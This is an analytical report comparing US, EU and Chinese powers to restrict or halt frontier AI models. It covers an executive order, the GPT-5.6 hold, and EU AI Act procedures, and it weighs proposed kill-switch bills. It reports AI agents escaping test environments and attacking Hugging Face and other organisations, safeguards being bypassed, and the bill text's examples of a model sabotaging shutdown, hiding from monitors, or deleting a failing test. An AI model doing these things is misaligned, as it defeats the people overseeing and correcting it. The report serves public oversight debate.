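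| Selecting trusted partners | The developer and the government together | None | The partners get early access |
| Public release | The developer | None | None |

The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although Engadget describes them as a review before public release. The public could wait much longer, because the order does not limit how long the partners may have a model to themselves. An earlier draft proposed 90 days for government access, according to The Washington Times (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the version Trump signed.

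A developer can refuse to take part without penalty, and nobody gains the power to block a model that does badly in the tests. The executive branch had good reason not to go further. In May, Scaling Laws' *An "FDA for AI" at the White House* (2026), a podcast with the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, had discussed the executive's lack of clear legal authority to vet models before release. The president could not create a binding licensing power by signing an order, because that power would have to come from Congress. Officials had also fought for weeks over how strict the programme should be.

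However, the order protects developers less than the White House official suggested by citing it as a bar on mandatory licensing. It states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement. A later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so the order did not stop Lutnick from imposing an export licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later. The order also gives nobody a right to sue, so if testers kept a model beyond 30 days, the developer could not take the government to court for breaking it.

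The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a significant choice. The NSA's knowledge of hacking makes it a sensible judge of AI systems' hacking skills, but its benchmarks are classified, so outsiders cannot check what threshold it uses or whether it applies the same one to everyone. Ropes & Gray also warned that the order's review windows and trusted partners could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

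That began within a month, before the benchmarks were due. Officials improvised the process for GPT-5.6. White House offices made the request, CAISI tested the model, and the government approved customers, although the order refers to choosing them in collaboration with the developer.

### Why a request can work like an order

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company complied because it believed complying was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and because it was helping the administration design a repeatable procedure for later models.

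That explanation assumes that refusing would have delayed the launch even longer. The government could have caused such a delay with its export powers, though not under the executive order. When news of the request broke on 25 June, Anthropic's Fable 5 had been offline for thirteen days and nobody had said when it would return. According to officials, whose account is disputed, Anthropic had prompted the order against it by refusing to fix or withdraw the model, so OpenAI could see what might follow a refusal.

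No published report says that Lutnick threatened OpenAI, and he had little need to. Altman could accept a delay that he expected to last a couple of weeks, or risk a shutdown of unknown length after customers had started using the product. Even a modest chance of a shutdown would have made the delay look like the better choice. The doubtful legal basis of the order against Anthropic would have helped OpenAI little, because the company would have needed months to win a lawsuit and the preview was over in under two weeks. In July the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau made the connection openly when he told Congress that companies now knew what tools his agency had.

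The government can also use its purchasing power, as it had against Anthropic since February. Any developer that sells to the government, or to companies that do, could reasonably fear similar treatment. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public, as The Straits Times notes, so they had even more to lose from an open fight with the administration.

None of this proves that OpenAI gave in to pressure. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, starting before the order against Anthropic, and Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea". He may have sincerely accepted the testing and resented only the government's control over customers. But refusing would be so risky that an outsider cannot tell whether a company agreed willingly or out of fear, even when the agreement is called "voluntary".

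### What the request gained and what it cost

The arrangement was quick, whereas a formal licensing decision might have taken months, and rivals could have released models with the same capabilities by then. It was also flexible, since OpenAI could add customers as testing went on. Officials made their request before GPT-5.6 reached the public, so no customer lost a service, whereas the order against Anthropic took away a product people were already using.

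Shared evidence was probably the greatest benefit. OpenAI's engineers could answer the government's questions while CAISI ran its tests, and each side could correct the other's mistakes. Anthropic and the government did comparable work on Fable 5 only after the shutdown.

On the other hand, no published standard set out what GPT-5.6 had to pass. "Mythos-like" is a comparison with another company's product, and it came from an unnamed source. Without a threshold, a developer cannot plan a launch, and nobody can check whether officials would have treated a less favoured company the same way. Axios saw the request as evidence that Anthropic was no longer being singled out. That is partly fair, since the government restricted two leading developers within a month, but it used a much milder measure against OpenAI. This was partly because GPT-5.6 was unreleased and officials had no report of a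 broken safeguard.

OpenAI also had nothing to appeal against. A court can review an order, at least in principle, but on the White House's account the government had made no decision. This suits officials because they can limit a release and leave the company responsible for it, with no government decision for voters or judges to examine. The businesses that OpenAI left out were in a weaker position than OpenAI, since they took no part in the talks and did not know why others had been chosen over them. Approving customers in secret leaves room for favouritism, even if nobody in this case abused it.

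Bargaining would be more unequal for a smaller developer. OpenAI could station experts in Washington, and its chief executive could speak to the Commerce Secretary directly. A start-up with one model and little cash might accept almost any condition to avoid a delay.

These drawbacks are tolerable for a short, one-off restriction on a model with new and poorly understood skills, but they become harder to defend each time the government repeats the process. The government could publish its criteria, set a deadline for each restriction and give the developer written reasons without losing much speed or having to reveal a classified test.

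### The White House accord

The June request dealt with the risk that customers would misuse a model. A limit on customers could not have prevented accidents inside the laboratories, such as a model breaking into another company's computers before its release. Over the following months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page statement that addresses this danger directly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

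- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

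That summary is a little unfair, since an outside audit could reveal problems that a company would prefer to ignore. Its value will depend on who the auditors are and what they look for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. The four commitments also don't require a company to publish the findings or to delay a model that fails. A board committee could decide to delay a model to fix a problem, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

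The accord could still make it more awkward for a company to refuse a request. If officials asked one of the six companies to hold back a model after a bad audit, they could point out that one of its leaders had signed the accord, although they could not enforce it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent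 will also be members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The force's charter calls for it to address AI threats while preventing overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, so the deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and system failures, then recommend better ways to respond, "including under authorities it already has", in the words of Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

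Those existing powers could matter more than any new law the group proposes. Ferguson's agency has ordered companies to delete models, Michael's department has excluded Anthropic from its contracts, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Lutnick, who used export law to halt Fable 5, is not among the four leaders. The group could recommend clear rules for when agencies may use such powers against a model, which would address many of OpenAI's complaints about GPT-5.6. If it only helps the agencies act together, the next informal request would be harder to refuse.

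The reports of the force's creation mention no recommendation on halting models, but Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced ones. He told CNBC on 30 September that the United States should not back away while other countries continued. He also said that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. Those laws mostly work after somebody has been hurt, so they are a poor substitute for testing before release.

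Clayton compared his approach to aviation, where the government had promoted both the industry and safety. The comparison supports stronger powers than he seems to want. Under rules published in advance, American regulators must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, and they can ground it if it proves unsafe.

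## Powers already in law in the European Union and China

The White House could only request that GPT-5.6 be held back, but officials in Brussels and Beijing can restrict AI services under published rules. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission act against a general-purpose model once it is on the market. China also requires many services to undergo a security assessment before release. By early December 2026, the Commission had used its new powers only to demand information from companies. In China, three large companies had decided to withdraw a popular feature by the time the rules on it took effect.

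### Which models pose a systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must document them, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. The Act adds safety duties only for models with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the model. A model that could help thousands of people break into hospital networks would probably qualify, while a chatbot that gives one customer bad legal advice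 would not.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The risks include cyber offence, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

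### From an alert to a recall

The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. The Act sets a different condition for each step:

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Alert by the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance |
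| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information received is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the Act or obstructed the Commission, intentionally or negligently |

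The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of its members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so at least 31 have to agree if every seat is filled. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, as the European Commission's *Article 90* page shows. The Commission can then decide whether to investigate, and it can also investigate without an alert.

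A request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access to source code and access through the provider's normal programming interface. The detailed rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let testers ask for the weights and everything the provider's own employees can access. Under these rules, the Commission can make the provider turn off its logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers try.

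Article 93 oddly sets stricter conditions for requesting a better filter than for recalling a model. The Commission can request the filter only after an evaluation has raised a serious, substantiated concern, but a recall need only be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article would let the Commission withdraw a model without testing it, perhaps because the provider refused to hand over its documentation. EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, and a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a filter, though this requirement is not in the article.

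Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under EU product-safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before adopting it. In an emergency it can act at once, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request under Article 93. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and give access to its file. Outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, on condition that they don't disclose confidential information, even to the company that hired them. The EU courts can then cancel,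 reduce or increase the fine. A provider could probably also ask the courts to annul a request to withdraw a model, because ignoring the request has legal consequences.

### The emergency power

The July regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline.

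The legal basis for emergency bans is open to question. The Commission wrote the regulation itself to fill in the details of the Act, citing two clauses that let it set out procedures for evaluations and fines. Neither clause mentions emergency bans, so a provider could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that Europe's legislators never granted. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the product-safety rules behind Article 94 provide for authorities to act quickly when they must. No court has considered the point, because the regulation only entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

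### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Models on sale before August 2025 have another year, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, but this matters little for the leading models, which are newer.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so his date is probably right. One set of questions covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission did not name its recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies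 that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that a reply was optional. According to Mondaq, companies can decline a simple request about an AI *system*, the finished product. But under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose *model* "shall supply the information requested".

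The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

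In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By that account, it had not yet evaluated either company's models under Article 92 or requested a measure under Article 93.

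Whether the Act covers these incidents is likely to be disputed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope, and that some argue it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

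The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better than its wording. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a company whose model escapes from a test has not supplied it to anyone. There would also be nothing to withdraw from customers. The Commission would do better to argue that the incidents show poor risk management at companies whose other models are on sale in Europe. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

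The slow start also reflects the AI Office's preference for talking to providers first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions the office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which these are not enough. The office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

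### A hosted model that helps attackers

Suppose a Canadian company sells Europeans access to a hosted model, and a software firm in Lyon that builds on it discovers that the model will write working attacks on hospital networks. The firm can complain to the AI Office. Because the company is outside the EU, the Act requires it to have appointed a representative there, whom the office can contact. The office would also supervise the company's own chatbot under the July 2026 amendments described in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities would supervise most products that other firms build on the model.

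The AI Office would probably first ask the company what tests it had run and what safeguards it had. The company might offer to block the dangerous requests or let only vetted security firms make them. The Commission could make that promise binding and close the case, which is the most likely outcome if the company cooperates.

If the company denied the problem, the office could test the model. Ordinary customer access might be enough to show that the filter fails. Testers would need a version without the filter to learn how much danger it was preventing. They would also need to check whether rival models could write the same attacks, which was the central dispute over Fable 5. The Commission would have the means to settle that question before acting.

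With good evidence from its evaluation, the Commission could ask for stronger safeguards and, if those failed, ask the company to stop supplying the model in the EU. The company could block European customers within minutes, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing. It could challenge the request in the EU courts, but would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended the request. The process could easily take months, because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation. If attacks had already begun, the emergency power would be faster, provided the company appeared to have broken one of its duties.

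But the Commission cannot switch off servers in Canada, and it would struggle to collect the fine from a company with no money or offices in Europe. Withdrawing the model from the EU would also leave it on sale everywhere else. A criminal in another country could still use it to find and exploit flaws in a Lyon hospital's systems, while the hospital's security staff could no longer use it to find those flaws. Stronger safeguards would protect Europeans better than a withdrawal, because a company that improves its filter will probably do so for all its customers. The US Commerce Department had more control over Anthropic because the company and its staff were in the United States.

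### China's checks before and after release

China's basic rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China, but not research or internal use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept their filing before launching a chatbot, so the process works much like licensing.

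After release, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. The authorities can warn the provider or set a deadline for a correction. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

China's measures cover more than physical danger. They require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power. A Chinese regulator can therefore halt a chatbot over the political content of its output, whereas systemic risk under the EU Act must come from a model's unusually powerful capabilities.

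### The withdrawal of human-like agents

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued further rules for services that imitate human personalities, effective 15 July. Many Chinese chatbots let users create a companion by typing a short description. Popular choices included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop stars, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

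The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that the new rules require providers to warn users about excessive use and intervene when they detect signs of addiction. Providers may not produce content that provokes extreme emotions in minors or encourages a dependence that displaces real relationships, and they may not train models on sensitive conversations.

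Tencent removed the feature from its Yuanbao chatbot in June. Alibaba's Qwen planned to drop its human-like agents on 10 July and other agent features on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao, with more than 300 million monthly users, was also due to close its own on 15 July. Doubao gave users until 15 October to export their conversations before it deleted them.

None of these accounts describes an order to ByteDance or Alibaba, or a rule that bans custom companions outright, so "forces" in The Decoder's headline slightly overstates what happened. ByteDance attributed the closure to "product adjustment", according to *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The article also quotes an industry observer, Liu Dingding, who thought the companies wanted both to comply and to spend less on products that earned little.

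Judging by the timing, the rules are the main explanation. A platform must prevent its companions from encouraging dependence, but it cannot easily check every companion that millions of users have described in their own words, and closing the feature removes that problem. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, which suggests that ByteDance wanted to keep the business but run it where it could build in the required warnings and checks.

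### The two systems compared

Both the EU and China base their powers on published rules. The EU's legal basis is firmer because the Parliament and the member states adopted the Act, although its emergency power and its reach over models in testing are doubtful. China's regulator wrote its own measures under broader laws on cybersecurity and data. Terms such as "extreme emotions" give the regulator wide discretion, so a cautious company will withdraw more than the rules require.

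The EU procedure is better on paper at providing reasons and testing evidence than anything the Commerce Department did in June. A provider would learn the grounds for a measure and could answer the findings, usually before it lost any customers. China has the advantage of checking a service before release, which can catch a problem before anyone relies on it. But the filing process does not produce a public account of why the regulator accepted one chatbot and delayed another, so outsiders cannot assess the regulator's evidence.

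Officials in both places can require a correction first and order a halt only if that fails, which is a sensible way to keep measures proportionate. The Chinese companies chose to remove companions without trying a correction first. Many of these companions were presumably harmless, and some users on the social network Weibo objected to losing long-time companions. A narrower change, such as closing the feature to minors, would have spared most of them, but it would have left the companies responsible for adults who became dependent.

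Arab 48 reports that the Commission's August requests also went to Chinese firms. This is some evidence of equal treatment, and it partly answers President Trump's complaint that Europe uses its technology laws against American companies. The Commission has not published the full list of recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether it left out a comparable developer. In China, the largest platforms all withdrew similar features within weeks of each other, but this reflects their own decisions more than even-handed regulation.

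The two differ most in judicial review. A company ordered to withdraw a model in Europe can take the Commission to a court that regularly rules against it. Chinese law also lets companies sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and a large technology company has strong reasons to avoid a dispute with its regulator. The users who lost their companions in July did not even have an official order to challenge.

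## Shutdown powers proposed in Congress and California

In 2026 no American law gave an official a general power to halt a dangerous AI model, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic in June. Between July and November, members of Congress, the state of California and Anthropic proposed powers specifically for halting such models. None had become law by early December. All the proposals would let a government stop a model in an emergency, but they differ on what counts as an emergency and whether a judge should rule before or after the model is switched off.

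### Five proposals side by side

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. On the same day, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, drafted a separate bill. Anthropic privately circulated a draft known as AEGIS, which became public in October. California's government published recommendations in November.

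| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Standard of proof | Judge before or after | Duration | Can the government destroy the model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | None stated | After | No limit | No, the company must preserve the weights | Introduced in the House |
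| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A preliminary determination, later a written finding | After, and normally only once the order is final | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No, only suspension or restriction | In House committees |
| Senate draft | Secretary of Commerce | Apparently a failure to take reasonable precautions | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Never introduced; talks stalled in September |
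| AEGIS draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | Not reported | Before | Not reported | Only suspension reported | Private draft |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | Compelling evidence | After | Until the danger has passed | Only a shutdown proposed | Awaiting legislation |

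Neither the Senate draft nor AEGIS is public, so their rows depend on press reports.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the week before the two House bills appeared, the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out complex cyberattacks when they broke out of the test environment.

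Limits on customers, such as those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, could not have prevented the attack. To stop a similar one, a government would need some power over models that a developer is still testing or using only in-house. The attack also made it much easier to explain to voters why a developer might need an off switch.

But the attack explains why the House bills received attention better than it explains their contents. Lieu's bill is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft that was already seven weeks old, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

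The June order against Anthropic was an earlier cause. Lieu, Obernolte and FRONTIER Act co-sponsor Scott Franklin had signed the letter asking Lutnick to justify that order. Lieu later wrote, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," and that Washington had improvised with a trade tool not designed for AI emergencies.

Pressure grew in September, as more companies disclosed incidents and Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers as reasons for binding government safety standards. The same events led California Governor Gavin Newsom to reconsider an idea he had rejected two years earlier.

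### Waiting for an incident or acting on a risk

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security can act only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds do not require harm. They include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, concealing its activity from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

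The clause on unintended goals is very broad. It arguably covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown in such a case, but the Secretary would still have many occasions to intervene.

The bill is surprisingly narrow in that it counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the models left that environment. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing". Lieu and Moran should settle this in the text, because a model that escapes from a test is one of the clearest examples of the rogue systems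 they want to stop.

The bill covers systems whose development would use more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The company must also offer the technology through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only publishes its models' weights therefore seems to be exempt, unless the Secretary changes the definition, which the bill allows.

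The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary act before anything has gone wrong if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

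The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which does not require the disaster itself to be near. Read literally, this would cover a model that creates a real chance today of an attack in two years. A judge might well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent". Obernolte and Trahan could remove the doubt by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

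Neither bill would clearly have supported the halt of Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards during testing, so their finding would not have been an incident under Lieu's bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to explain how their technique created a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The Senate negotiators considered a different test, a "duty of care". The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a republished Reuters report based on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block unsafe models. The duty would put more of the burden on the developer, which knows its own precautions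 best. But "reasonable" is a vague standard for deciding whether a company may sell its main product, and the senators never published a text that might have made it more precise.

### Rules for ending a halt

In his June letter, Lutnick did not tell Anthropic what it had to do to get the order lifted, and the order applied "until further notice." The FRONTIER Act would correct both faults. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not reissue it on the same facts.

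To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any possible repair. The developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

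An order could also cover only particular users, uses or means of access. That would have allowed Lutnick, for instance, to restrict the use of Fable 5 for cybersecurity requests and leave the model available for other uses.

The AI Kill Switch Act offers a similar choice of measures, from suspending one account to shutting down the model. Its most serious weakness is that it sets no time limit on an order and no duty to lift it when the danger ends. The Secretary would have to report the order to Congress, which might discourage an indefinite shutdown, but the report alone could not end one.

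The penalties also differ. Homeland Security could fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to keep the model running while it contested the order. However, the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower maximum fine of $10 million a day, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years, which executives would probably take more seriously than a fine.

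### Whether officials could still use other powers

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export controls as they are, so a Commerce Secretary who disliked the Act's procedures could instead send another letter like the one in June.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But a future secretary could cite laws about foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick's June letter did, and deny that catastrophic risk was a reason for the restriction. A court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

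Informal requests are even harder to control. The bill would make an improper restriction unenforceable, but the White House's request to OpenAI was already unenforceable. But developers would have less to fear from refusing such requests, because the bill would stop the government from using some of its other powers.

ARI, which praised Lieu's bill, objects that the FRONTIER Act lets a developer decide whether to release a dangerous model. The developer would weigh the benefits against the risks itself and has an incentive to favour release, although independent evaluators would review the largest developers. The objection is fair, and the emergency power only partly addresses it. If the Secretary acts after release, customers may already depend on the model, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy.

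### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in a June essay for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The company set out its proposals in an "Advanced AI Framework" the same month and later turned them into the AEGIS draft. Its representatives pitched the draft to lawmakers, and Politico revealed it on 16 October.

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

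The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, even after concluding that the risk was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. None of the published accounts mentions a power to destroy a model, so a company that lost in court would keep the model's weights and could resume the service if the judge lifted the suspension.

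Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly examine the developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

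Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by then had caused damage on the scale of the threshold. The threshold applies to the harm a model might cause, so officials would not have to wait for 50 deaths. Proving the risk is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a past incident on that scale. A judge might accept that a model can escape its developer's control but still ask how the escape would lead to $1 billion in damage.

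Anthropic has an interest in these limits. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out that the company would be subject to the rules it wrote. Lutnick would probably have failed to get a court order against Fable 5 on the evidence now public, and the Pentagon could not have used this bill to suspend Claude. The draft is still a concession, because Anthropic asked Congress to create a power that officials could use against its own products.

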